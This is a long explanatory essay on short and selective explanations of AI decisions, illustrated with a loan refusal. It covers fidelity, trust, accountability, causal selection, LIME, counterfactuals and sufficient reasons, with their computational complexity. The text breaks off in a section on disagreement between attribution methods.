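# Short and selective explanations of AI reasoning: user effort, accuracy, trust and accountability

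## What a short explanation is and what is claimed for it

An AI system can accompany its answer with an explanation, which is text or a display that gives reasons for the answer. Modern systems reach their answers through millions of small numerical steps, far more than anyone could read, so the explanations people see nearly always give only a few chosen reasons or summarise a longer text. Some legal scholars and researchers in explainable AI (the field that tries to make such systems understandable) hold that a short explanation can be enough to give people good grounds to trust an answer and to help them hold someone responsible for it. They also hold that it takes little effort to read and doesn't make the system's answers worse.

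Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan application. A bank employee must approve the refusal before it takes effect, and an auditor reviews the decision a year later. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes what people in roughly these positions want. The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and some idea of what she could change to get a loan next time. The employee wants to know whether the recommendation is sound, and might compare the file with those of similar past applicants. Someone who checks the bank from outside wants to know how the system behaves across all its cases and whether this behaviour complies with the law, and has little use for the reasons given to one applicant.

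Their interests also conflict. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their role in relation to a system, and points out that a lender may not want an applicant to understand the system too well, because the applicant could then game it. Auditors and regulators may demand rigorous documentation, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes, but few applicants would want to read it.

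### Outputs, features and reasoning traces

The refusal is the system's output, which means anything a system produces or does when it performs a task. Features are the facts about the applicant that the system uses, such as her income or her debts. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation broadly, as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it.

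Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) ask for more in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They think an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the output, so it should answer at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases have different outcomes? Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the explanation, the information a system provides, from the interpretation, the understanding a person gains from it, so a letter can contain a good explanation that its reader does not understand.

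Many newer systems are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Such a model often writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. If the bank's system were a language model, its trace might run to several pages about payslips, rent and old debts before it reached a recommendation. The model may not have computed its answer in the way the trace describes, so Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, do not treat traces as faithful records. They also distinguish the trace from the form in which a user sees it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) lists three such forms: the answer alone, the full trace, and a summary of the trace, which several AI companies now display.

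### Selective and condensed explanations

An explanation can be short in two ways. A selective explanation gives only some of the reasons behind an output. A condensed explanation restates the reasoning in fewer words, whether or not it drops any reasons.

Suppose that four facts led the bank's system to recommend refusal: the applicant earns £30,000 a year, already owes £12,000, missed a payment last spring, and has been in her job for only eight months. A letter that says "we refused the loan because you missed a payment last spring" is selective. A note that reads "low income, high debt, one missed payment, short time in job" is condensed but not selective, because it includes all four reasons. A letter with two full paragraphs about the missed payment, giving the date, the amount, the reminders and the number of days before she paid, would be selective but not condensed. It would be much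 longer than the note and still leave out three of the reasons. Most summaries of a long reasoning trace are probably both selective and condensed, because a writer who cuts ten pages to five lines is unlikely to keep every step.

The two kinds of shortening omit different information. The selective letter leaves out some reasons, so the applicant may make every payment on time, apply again, and be refused again because of debts the letter didn't mention. The condensed note gives every reason but doesn't explain how they combine, so she can't tell how much debt is too much or whether her debt alone would have led to the refusal.

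People ordinarily leave out some reasons when they explain something. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) uses the claim that eating less beef helps against climate change as an example. Most people would accept methane from cattle as the explanation. A speaker might also mention land use and deforestation, which matter too, but nobody would mention the electricity that powers the cattle fences. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this habit to a general rule of conversation, that speakers should say only what is necessary and relevant to the person asking. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), complete explanations hardly exist, and a partial cause can still tell a particular person something useful for a particular purpose. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, apply the idea to machines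 and define a selective explanation as a subset of the model's reasoning that fits what the recipient would want to know.

### Three things called accuracy

The promise of a short explanation "without loss of accuracy" is ambiguous, because "accuracy" can refer to the AI system, the explanation or the person who uses both.

Model accuracy is how often the AI system's own answers are right. For the bank, this is how often the system correctly predicts whether someone will repay. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what actually determined the output; papers on language models often call it faithfulness. Decision accuracy is how often the person using the system decides correctly, which for the bank means how often the employee approves the right refusals and stops the wrong ones. Some authors use these terms differently. Phillips and colleagues, for instance, use "decision accuracy"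 for the correctness of the system's own judgement, and "explanation accuracy" for something close to fidelity.

The system's recommendation, its explanation and the employee's decision can be right or wrong in different combinations. In one case, the applicant would have defaulted, so the system is right to recommend refusal. Its explanation cites her income, although her postcode was the deciding factor. The employee thinks her income is adequate, overrules the system and grants a loan that will go bad. The false explanation contributed to the wrong decision. In another case, the system recommends refusing a sound applicant and truthfully explains that it counted a debt of £12,000. The employee knows that the applicant paid off this debt years ago, so the faithful explanation reveals the system's mistake and the employee grants the loan.

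A false explanation can be very convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper describes how a system can give plausible explanations that aren't faithful. Engineers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, then use it to explain another model's decisions. The generator learns to produce reasons that sound good, but nothing in this set-up ensures that the model used them.

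Shortening an explanation can make it somewhat less faithful even when nothing in it is made up. Phillips and colleagues observe that a brief explanation may be very easy to understand but describe the system incompletely, while a detailed one may be faithful but of little use to many readers. They don't conclude that detail is always better. A weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why the forecasters issued it, but a longer text would serve people worse at that moment, whereas a loan applicant has more time to read an explanation.

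### Trust, reliance and accountability

Trust is an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adopts the definition of the automation researchers Lee and See, who say that a person trusts an agent if she expects it to help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's recommendation. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by watching what they do.

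Trust and reliance often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they have little trust in. An employee with forty files to clear before noon could easily be in that position. Raees and Papangelis also explain why the amount of reliance is a poor measure of how well people use a system. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. An employee who approves everything a very accurate system recommends will have a good record, but she is merely complying, and her record doesn't show what she would do with a bad recommendation.

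Trust can also be more or less deserved. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A system is trustworthy, in this sense, if it can be counted on to do some specified thing. The definition is demanding because it depends on where the trust came from. If the employee trusts the system because its explanations are fluent and polite, her trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent.

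*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This relationship can exist without anyone feeling trust. In the loan case the bank is the actor, and the forum could be a regulator, a court or an auditor with the power to report what she finds. Bovens insists that transparency alone is not enough. A bank could publish its reasons for every refusal and still not be accountable, because nobody in particular would have the job of examining them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same structure to AI, with loan decisions among its examples, and states that there is no accountability without sanctions. An explanation therefore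 supplies material for accountability, but other people and institutions have to examine it, pass judgement and impose consequences.

### The claim and its premises

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, make an especially strong form of the case for short explanations. They propose giving the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to her case that would have changed the output. In their two-sentence example, the bank refused the loan because her income was £30,000, and she would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. They describe such statements as "easily digestible" and argue that they help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time. They argue that none of this requires opening the "black box" and describing the system's internal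 logic. Opening it might not help much anyway. They point out that the neural networks of the time had more than ten million parameters (the adjustable numbers that control their behaviour), while human working memory holds around seven items.

Wachter and colleagues write mainly on behalf of the person affected by a decision. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) also considers other readers and makes a more modest claim, that short and very directed explanations are likely to suit ordinary users when the goal is their trust and understanding. To meet a legal duty to explain, experts will probably need a lot of detail and a lot of time to study it, so one system may have to produce different explanations for different people. The two positions are broadly compatible for the applicant, but it is much less clear that a two-sentence explanation could satisfy the auditor.

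In its full form the claim needs seven premises.

1. It is possible to choose a few reasons well, so that the reader gets the ones she needs.
2. The short account stays true to the system.
3. Producing it does not make the model less accurate.
4. It costs the user less time and effort.
5. The user decides as well with it, or better.
6. The trust that results is deserved.
7. The people who have a right to an account receive one.

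Two of these are comparisons, and the answer may depend on what the short explanation is compared with. A short explanation could easily take less effort than a full reasoning trace and more than an answer alone. It could also be a better guide to decisions than one of them and a worse guide than the other.

Any one premise can fail while the rest hold. In its letter, the bank might give the applicant a true, brief reason that she already knew or can do nothing about, which is a failure of selection only. It might give a convincing reason that the system never used; the employee could still decide correctly, and the auditor could still find the real reason in the bank's records. Or the bank might replace its system with a simpler one whose reasons are short and entirely faithful, but which makes more mistakes than the old one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list this loss of accuracy among the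 common worries about demanding explanations.

It is hard to judge a reader's effort from the length of a text. An employee can read four words in seconds, but checking them can take an afternoon if she has to reconstruct everything they leave out. Even a true and easily read explanation can lead to a bad decision, because she may glance at a sensible-looking reason and approve a refusal that she would have questioned if the system had given no reason. Lai and colleagues point out that people seldom explain themselves to help the listener find flaws in their reasoning, whereas an employee who has to catch the system's mistakes needs that help.

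Trust can be undeserved even while decisions are turning out well. If the employee trusts the system because of how its explanations read, she may decide correctly for years and then keep trusting it after its recommendations get worse. Even if the bank gives true reasons and has careful staff and a reliable system, its letter to the applicant may not name anyone she can question or anyone who could reverse the decision.

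## How an explanation chooses which reasons to give

Any event has far more causes than people mention when they explain it. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story, a few paragraphs long, in which a Mr Jones dies because a truck hits his car. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* cites a diagram of the story's causal chain, which has more than 20 events and 30 causes. Readers mentioned very few of them when asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to mention the route if Mr Jones had taken an unusual one home, and the time if he had left early.

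Woodward writes in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that experiments have found regular patterns in which causes people pick, and that many of these patterns serve a purpose. Some philosophers had earlier thought the choice arbitrary. John Stuart Mill held that it was strictly wrong to pick out one cause over the others, and David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination".

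### How people choose

People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. Germund Hesslow argued that an explanation accounts for a difference between the case at hand and a comparison case, so any cause that both cases share drops out. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) builds on this idea with the example of the US dropping the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the question is why the US used the bomb instead of conventional means to defeat Japan, the explanation is that taking one Pacific island after another would have killed a great many people. If the question is why the US bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the explanation is that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The war with Japan was also a necessary condition, but it doesn't help answer the first question because it is part of both alternatives.

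People also tend to explain an event by its abnormal causes. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 depended on both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but only the seals sound like an explanation. Hilton and Slugoski attributed this to oxygen being present at every launch, unlike faulty seals. Cheng and Novick (1991) distinguish this account from two others. In one, speakers leave out oxygen because the listener already knows about it. In the other, a cause has to vary along with its effect across the events the speaker has in mind, and oxygen doesn't vary.

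The preference for abnormal causes can reverse, depending on how the causes combine. In an experiment that Woodward discusses, a secretary runs out of pens because a staff member and a faculty member each took one, though only staff were allowed to. People blame the faculty member more, for breaking the rule. But when either of two causes would have been enough alone, people favour the more normal one. Woodward considers several possible reasons for these patterns, including that people pick the cause that would be best to intervene on, but he doesn't think any of them fits all the data.

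Control also affects which causes people select. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes a study about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious; she later dies. Three of the four causes of his delay are outside his control, such as heavy traffic, and the fourth is his decision to stop at a bar. People asked which event they would undo overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him.

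Which reasons an explanation gives also depends on who is asking. Hilton applies two of the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims to explanations, which should say only what is necessary (the maxim of quantity) and relevant (the maxim of relation). The experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* support him. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and then explained the assault to another person. They chose different causes depending on whether that person already knew about George or about the fight.

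Saying more than is needed breaks the maxim of quantity and can mislead a listener, even if every added fact is true. Tetlock and Boettger, whose work Miller also reviews, told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the facts had been selected at random, which suggests that readers normally assume a fact is included because it matters. A bank that adds minor reasons to its letter may therefore make the main reason look weaker than it was.

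People also like explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms by either one disease that causes both or two diseases that cause one each. Of those given this choice, 96% found the single disease more satisfying. They didn't know how common the diseases were, so one disease may have been a sensible guess. But when Lombrozo gave people this information in later experiments, they still needed disproportionate evidence before they preferred two diseases. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also overestimated how common its disease was. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a weaker preference when there was only one effect to explain, and the opposite preference under some conditions. A loan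 refusal is a single effect, so people may prefer a one-reason letter less strongly than Lombrozo's 96% suggests.

These criteria can lead to different reasons for the same refusal. The loan applicant from earlier has a low income, debt, a missed payment and a short time in her job. If she asks why a friend with the same income got a loan, her income can't explain the difference. If few applicants miss payments, the missed payment is the abnormal cause. Her debt is probably the fact she can do most about. And if she knows all this already but doesn't know that the bank counts months in a job, her short time in the job is the most informative reason to give.

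### How algorithms choose

The best-known algorithms for selecting reasons date from the 2010s or earlier and use no information about the reader. Many start with feature attributions, which measure how strongly each feature pushed the output one way or the other. Suppose the applicant's debt gets 0.30 towards refusal, the missed payment 0.25, her income 0.15 and her time in the job 0.10. The developer picks a number k, and the program shows the k features with the largest numbers. If k is two, the program shows her the debt and the missed payment.

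The ranking of reasons depends on a comparison the reader may never see. *Explaining Explanations in AI* points out that to measure how much a salary contributed to a loan decision, a program has to replace it with another valid salary, and it isn't clear which one. An applicant's £30,000 salary looks like a point in her favour when compared with £25,000, but it could become the main reason for refusal when compared with £60,000.

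LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, limits the length of the explanation while computing it. It looks for a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Its objective is to find the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complicated model, and π gives more weight to cases that resemble the applicant's. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on those cases, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The program makes many altered copies of the file by switching features on and off, runs the bank's system on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results. For text, the designers set the penalty to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for anything longer. A person has to choose K, and the program then searches for a good imitation within that limit.

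A counterfactual explanation requires a different kind of search. In the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, the program looks for an altered file c that solves

min over c, max over λ: λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

The applicant's real file is x, and T is the output she wants, such as a score high enough for approval. The first term grows as the altered file's output gets further from T, and the program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough. The second term, d, keeps the changes small by penalizing the distance between the altered file and the real one.

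The choice of distance measure, d, affects which reasons a loan applicant is given. Suppose she would get the loan if her income rose by £15,000, or if it rose by £6,000 and her debt fell by £4,000, and that incomes typically vary by £10,000 among applicants and debts by £4,000. In these units, the first option is a change of 1.5, and the second is changes of 0.6 and 1.0. If the program adds the changes, the first option is closer (1.5 against 1.6), and the letter mentions only income. If it squares them before adding, the second is closer (1.36 against 2.25), and the letter mentions both income and debt. Wachter and colleagues preferred plain addition because it tends to concentrate the change in a few features. For text, a program can instead look for words to delete. Martens and Provost searched for the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as pornographic.

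Counterfactual explanations give people the contrast they look for, and a good distance measure keeps the explanations simple. But a change that is small in the data can be impossible for a person to make, and none of these calculations accounts for what they already know.

### Choosing what the reader finds relevant

In 2023 Lai and colleagues proposed a framework for choosing reasons that suit the reader. People first comment on a small sample of cases, and a second model then uses their comments to predict which reasons they would want to see in new cases. Depending on the goal, the framework can select reasons for their relevance, abnormality or changeability. For a loan officer it might favour the features she considers important for judging risk, and for an applicant, the features the applicant can change.

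The test of the relevance goal used film reviews. An AI system judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME picked the ten words that had most influenced that judgement. In the input step, participants marked relevant words in ten reviews, which gave roughly a hundred labels per person. The second model represented each word as a list of 100 numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to learn to separate the words a participant had marked from a random set of unmarked ones. It could then make predictions about words she had never seen. If she had marked "excellent", for example, it would probably rate "superb" as relevant too. In new reviews, the model greyed out any of LIME's ten words that it predicted she would find irrelevant.

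The first experiment had 118 participants and produced no significant improvement in decisions. All of them judged the same 20 reviews, and most of their mistakes were on two of these. Participants who criticised the AI's highlighted words approved 51.9 different words on average, while those who had to think of relevant words themselves supplied only 11.1, mostly positive ones. In that case the second model had so few words to learn from that it often greyed out useful ones such as "best".

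The second experiment, with 161 participants, replaced personal input with the majority view of earlier participants and included a condition with randomly chosen reviews. On those reviews, decision accuracy rose from 74.6% with ordinary explanations to 81.8% with selective ones, and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. There was again no gain on the original 20 reviews, so the benefit depends on which reviews are used.

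The gain in accuracy from selective explanations would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Lai and colleagues deliberately included many errors, so the AI was wrong on half of the test reviews, compared with about 15% of reviews in general. Their figures imply that people accepted the AI's correct answers 93.6% of the time with ordinary explanations and 95.1% with selective ones. If people behaved the same way with the usual mix of right and wrong answers, selective explanations would raise their accuracy from about 88% to about 91%.

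Giving input may explain some of the benefits. In the first experiment, people who had given input found the AI more useful than the control group did and worked slightly faster, but they also found the task more demanding. All three differences disappeared in the second experiment, where nobody gave input. Lai and colleagues conclude that people liked having some control and had gained practice. Neither experiment had a group that gave input and then saw ordinary explanations, which would have separated the effect of giving input from the effect of selective explanations more cleanly. But input can't explain the improvement in decisions, which appeared only in the second experiment. People also felt that they understood the AI better in both experiments.

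A more serious worry is that selecting by relevance could hide a surprising but decisive reason. Suppose the bank's system refused the applicant mainly because of her postcode. A panel of loan officers would probably mark postcodes as irrelevant to risk, so the program would play down the fact that the employee and the auditor most need to see. People tend to emphasise such a fact when they explain things to each other, because they favour what is abnormal.

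Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension between selectivity and faithfulness and suggest several ways to handle it. One, which they used in their experiments, is to grey out unexpected reasons instead of deleting them, so that readers can still see what influenced the AI. Another is to select abnormal reasons when readers are looking for errors. This should be feasible, because a model that predicts which reasons a reader would dismiss can also be used to highlight them.

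In the experiments, greying out odd words also made the AI's mistakes easier to notice. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. This helped because participants could read the whole review and knew what praise looks like. An employee who sees only the sensible reasons for a refusal can't check them this way, and hiding the postcode would make a bad decision look better. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for changing the emphasis among reasons than for leaving reasons out.

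### Choosing by the effect on the reader

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) present a system called X-Selector in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*. It predicts what the user would decide after seeing each possible combination of explanations, then shows the combination expected to bring the user's decision closest to the one the AI recommends.

One study tested a way of choosing explanations in a simulated stock market, where participants traded three million virtual yen over 60 days. An AI forecast whether a share would rise, fall or stay about level. For each of the three possible forecasts, the system had an image marking the parts of the price chart that supported it and two supporting sentences written by the language model GPT-4V, giving nine explanations and 512 possible combinations. One model, trained on earlier participants, predicted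 how much a user would buy or sell after seeing each combination. A second model calculated how much the user should trade to make the most money, but the system never showed the user this recommendation.

X-Selector used explanations to influence the size of people's trades. To steer them towards buying a moderate amount, for example, it might show only the image supporting a rise, without the sentences. In a period when the AI's forecasts were 75% accurate, users followed its hidden recommendations more closely, and they generally ended up with more money than people who saw all nine explanations or only those for the most likely forecast. In a period when the forecasts were no better than chance, X-Selector users did worse than those who saw all nine explanations. These comparisons are tentative because the X-Selector groups had only 39 and 35 people, the other groups came from an earlier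 experiment, and Fukuchi and Yamada report no significance tests.

One could reasonably object that this is persuasion, because X-Selector minimises the gap between the user's decision and the AI's. That gap does not measure whether the explanations reflect how the AI reached its forecast or whether the forecast is right. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that an explainer could choose reasons to discourage people from contesting a decision, and a bank could use the same method to find the letter least likely to produce a complaint.

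Fukuchi and Yamada defend their design as libertarian paternalism, which means steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They note that users did not follow the recommendations more closely when the AI was unreliable, which may mean people judged its reliability for themselves. But this didn't help them trade better, and people can't easily adjust for steering they don't know about.

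A better defence is that every selection influences the reader. Showing only the reasons for the most likely forecast is one-sided too, and people choose their explanations partly to make an impression. If influence is unavoidable, its goal is what matters. An earlier system by Fukuchi and Yamada had a more defensible goal, which was to discourage both overreliance and under-reliance. It predicted whether a user would hand a task to the AI and chose explanations accordingly. To do that well, a system needs a good estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong, and it could also simply show the user that estimate.

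## What is lost when reasons are left out

Suppose a bank considers ten facts about a loan applicant, but its refusal letter mentions only two. Those two facts fully justify the refusal only if the bank would have refused anyone who shared them, whatever the other eight were. Otherwise, the letter leaves out part of the reason. Computer scientists have turned this idea into an exact test, which can be used to measure how much a short explanation omits.

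### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that fixes the system's output whatever the other facts are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition roughly as

f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every z

Here f is the bank's system, x is the applicant's file, S is the set of facts in the letter, and R is the rest of the file. The test keeps the facts in S fixed, replaces R with the corresponding facts from another possible file z, and runs the system again. If the output stays the same for every z, S is a sufficient reason.

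The whole file always passes this test, so researchers look for smaller sets of facts that also pass. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any fact from it makes it insufficient. A minimal reason isn't always the smallest one, because a different set with fewer facts may also be sufficient.

An explanation fails the test if even one unlikely combination of unstated facts changes the output. A probabilistic version requires only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when the unstated facts take random values. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a bank customer who wants a reason for her refusal, with δ = 0.95. She would receive a few facts from her application, and the bank would refuse at least 95% of applicants who share them.

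### A loan score worked through

Suppose a bank gives 3 points for an income above £35,000 (A), 2 for low debt (B), 2 for a record with no missed payments (C), 1 for two years in the same job (D) and 1 for a savings account with the bank (E). Each letter stands for 1 if the applicant meets the condition and 0 if she doesn't. Her score is

3A + 2B + 2C + D + E

and the bank approves the loan if the score is 5 or more. Maya has a low income and high debt but meets the other three conditions. She scores 4, and the bank refuses her.

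The table shows how well different letters to Maya would explain the refusal, assuming each unstated fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Facts in the letter | Possible files | Files the bank refuses | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| A missing | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| A missing, C present | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| A missing, C, D and E present | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| A and B missing | 8 | 8 | 100% |

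Without the 3 points for income, an applicant can reach 5 only with low debt, a clean payment record and at least one of the two single-point items. Three of the 16 possible files meet these conditions, so Maya's low income alone gives a 13/16 probability of scoring below 5. Her low income and high debt together are a sufficient reason, because the remaining items add up to only 4 points.

A longer letter can explain a decision less well than a shorter one. If the bank lists four true facts about Maya and leaves out only her debt, the letter explains the refusal no better than a blank page would, because given those four facts, the decision still depends on her debt.

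A counterfactual explanation for Maya can be shorter than any sufficient reason. She would have scored 7 with a higher income or 6 with low debt, so the bank could truthfully name either change on its own. But neither her income nor her debt alone is sufficient for the refusal, because changing the other would still reverse it. A sufficient reason has to include at least one fact from every set of changes that would reverse the decision, while a counterfactual explanation needs only one such set.

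If the bank mentions only her income, Maya doesn't learn that paying off debt, which might be easier for her, would also have worked. The counterfactual assumes that the rest of her file stays the same. If she pays off her debt but misses a payment along the way, she is back at 4 points.

The 81% in the table depends heavily on the assumption about the unstated facts. Suppose nine in ten applicants meet each of conditions B to E, and the conditions are independent. An applicant with a low income now has about an 80% chance of approval, so the probability of rejection given "your income is too low" falls from 81% to about 20%. Low income and high debt together still make rejection certain. A bank that quotes a probability should therefore say which population the figure is based on.

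Some combinations of facts may also be impossible. If the bank counted debt as low only for people who earn more than £35,000, nobody could have B without A, and Maya's low income would be a sufficient reason by itself. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) deals with such restrictions and argues that existing definitions can produce superfluous and redundant explanations, exponentially many for a single case.

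Another applicant, Tom, has a good income but nothing else in his favour, so he scores 3 and is refused. There are two minimal sufficient reasons for the refusal. Both include his high debt and missed payments, but one adds his short time in the job and the other adds his lack of a savings account. Each reason consists of three true facts that guarantee the refusal. A bank that does not want to admit that it favours its own savers can send Tom a letter that gives only the first reason, which does not mention savings.

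### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

Anyone can check Maya's 32 possible files by hand, but 50 yes-or-no features give more than a quadrillion possible files, so a program needs a way to avoid trying them all. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard the search is for different types of model.

For a linear model, such as the loan score, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. A program ranks the facts by how many points they contribute to the outcome and takes them from the top until the output is fixed. For a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, the same search is NP-complete, even though people usually regard decision trees as easy to understand. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no method is fast in every case. For a neural network, even checking whether a given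 set of facts is sufficient is hard, and finding the smallest set would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly.

The smallest counterfactual is easier to find. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding it is fast for linear models and decision trees, and NP-complete for neural networks.

Finding a reason that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that for a neural network with n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a probabilistic reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Listing all n features gives a reason at most n times as long as the smallest non-empty one, so even a slightly better guarantee than that is NP-hard. For ensembles of decision trees, which combine the outputs of many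 trees, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) found that most kinds of explanation become tractable when there are few trees, with the smallest sufficient reason as the only exception.

In 2026 Bassan, Huang and Katz traced part of the difficulty to the effect in Maya's table, where adding a true fact can lower the probability. A program therefore can't assume that a longer reason is better and shorten it step by step. They also proved that this problem disappears when the question concerns the whole model instead of one case. When the question is which features fix the output on average across all cases, each added feature either raises the average or leaves it unchanged. With a fixed dataset, a program can then find a minimal set quickly, even for a neural network, and can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest. They proved that no bounded guarantee of this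 kind is possible for single cases. An auditor asking how the bank's system works in general may therefore be able to get a provably short answer, while an applicant asking about one decision can't.

Linear models are still the easiest case, though computing the exact probability is hard even for them. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by allowing a small margin around δ, arguing that a customer won't care whether her explanation holds for 95% of applicants or 94.9997%. Their program estimates the probability from random files and searches for the point in the ranked list where that probability is high enough. They acknowledge that with 500 features the program already takes a lot of computation at fairly ordinary settings.

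These results all concern the worst case, and programs do find minimal reasons in practice. They start from the whole file and release one fact at a time, leaving it out of the explanation if they can prove that the output still can't change. The order affects which facts remain. In Tom's case, a program that releases his job first keeps the savings account in the explanation, and vice versa. The proofs are slow for neural networks, because the program may need one for each feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds them up by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. It merges them so that any reason sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

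### How long sufficient reasons are

For ordinary tabular data, sufficient reasons are often slightly too long for a reader, but they become much shorter if the reader accepts some uncertainty. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports an average of 12 features for two chess datasets, more than people can easily hold in mind. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) cut the average from 10 features to 5 for decision trees that detect spam email, while keeping the probability above 0.95.

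The saving can be far larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, where the first is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For a case with every feature present, a sufficient reason needs 251 of them. The first feature alone gives the same result with a probability above 0.999999, because the other 999, set at random, almost always add up to at least 250 points. They also proved that for some linear models a slightly higher δ requires a much longer explanation, so judging an explanation's length without knowing its δ is risky.

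Images need much longer reasons. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) computed minimal reasons for four small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. They averaged from about 114 to 333 input features, and for the digits each feature is one of 784 pixels. These reasons also guarantee less than Maya's does, since they hold only if the brightness of the other pixels changes slightly.

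A network can learn to rely on fewer features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained networks to output a short sufficient reason along with each answer. For handwritten digits, the reasons covered 1.4% of the image, or about 11 pixels, and deliberate attempts to change the answer by altering the other pixels failed in 99% of cases. These tests don't prove that the reasons are sufficient, but they suggest that much of a reason's length comes from how engineers train the network. On a large collection of photographs, the reasons covered less than 0.5% of the image, but the answer stayed the same in only 81% of cases.

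Their results for very short explanations are less encouraging on text. Anchors, a popular method for finding sufficient reasons, picked out about 1% of the words in a film review. The system's verdict stayed the same 89% of the time when the researchers replaced the other words with random ones, but only 40% of the time when they blanked them out. The networks trained to explain themselves selected 29% of the words and gave the same verdict 98% of the time with the rest blanked out. With random replacements, they needed half the words to reach 96%.

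This comparison is less clear than it looks, for two reasons. The methods explained different networks, and the one Anchors explained had ordinary training. A review with 99% of its words blanked out is also unlike anything in an ordinary network's training data, so a changed verdict may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Still, the system often needs much more than a few highlighted words to reach its verdict.

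### When methods disagree about the top reasons

Many of the short explanations in use list the top few features from an attribution method, without trying to be sufficient, and different methods often produce different lists. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

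The researchers define feature agreement as the share of features that two top-k lists have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both lists) / k

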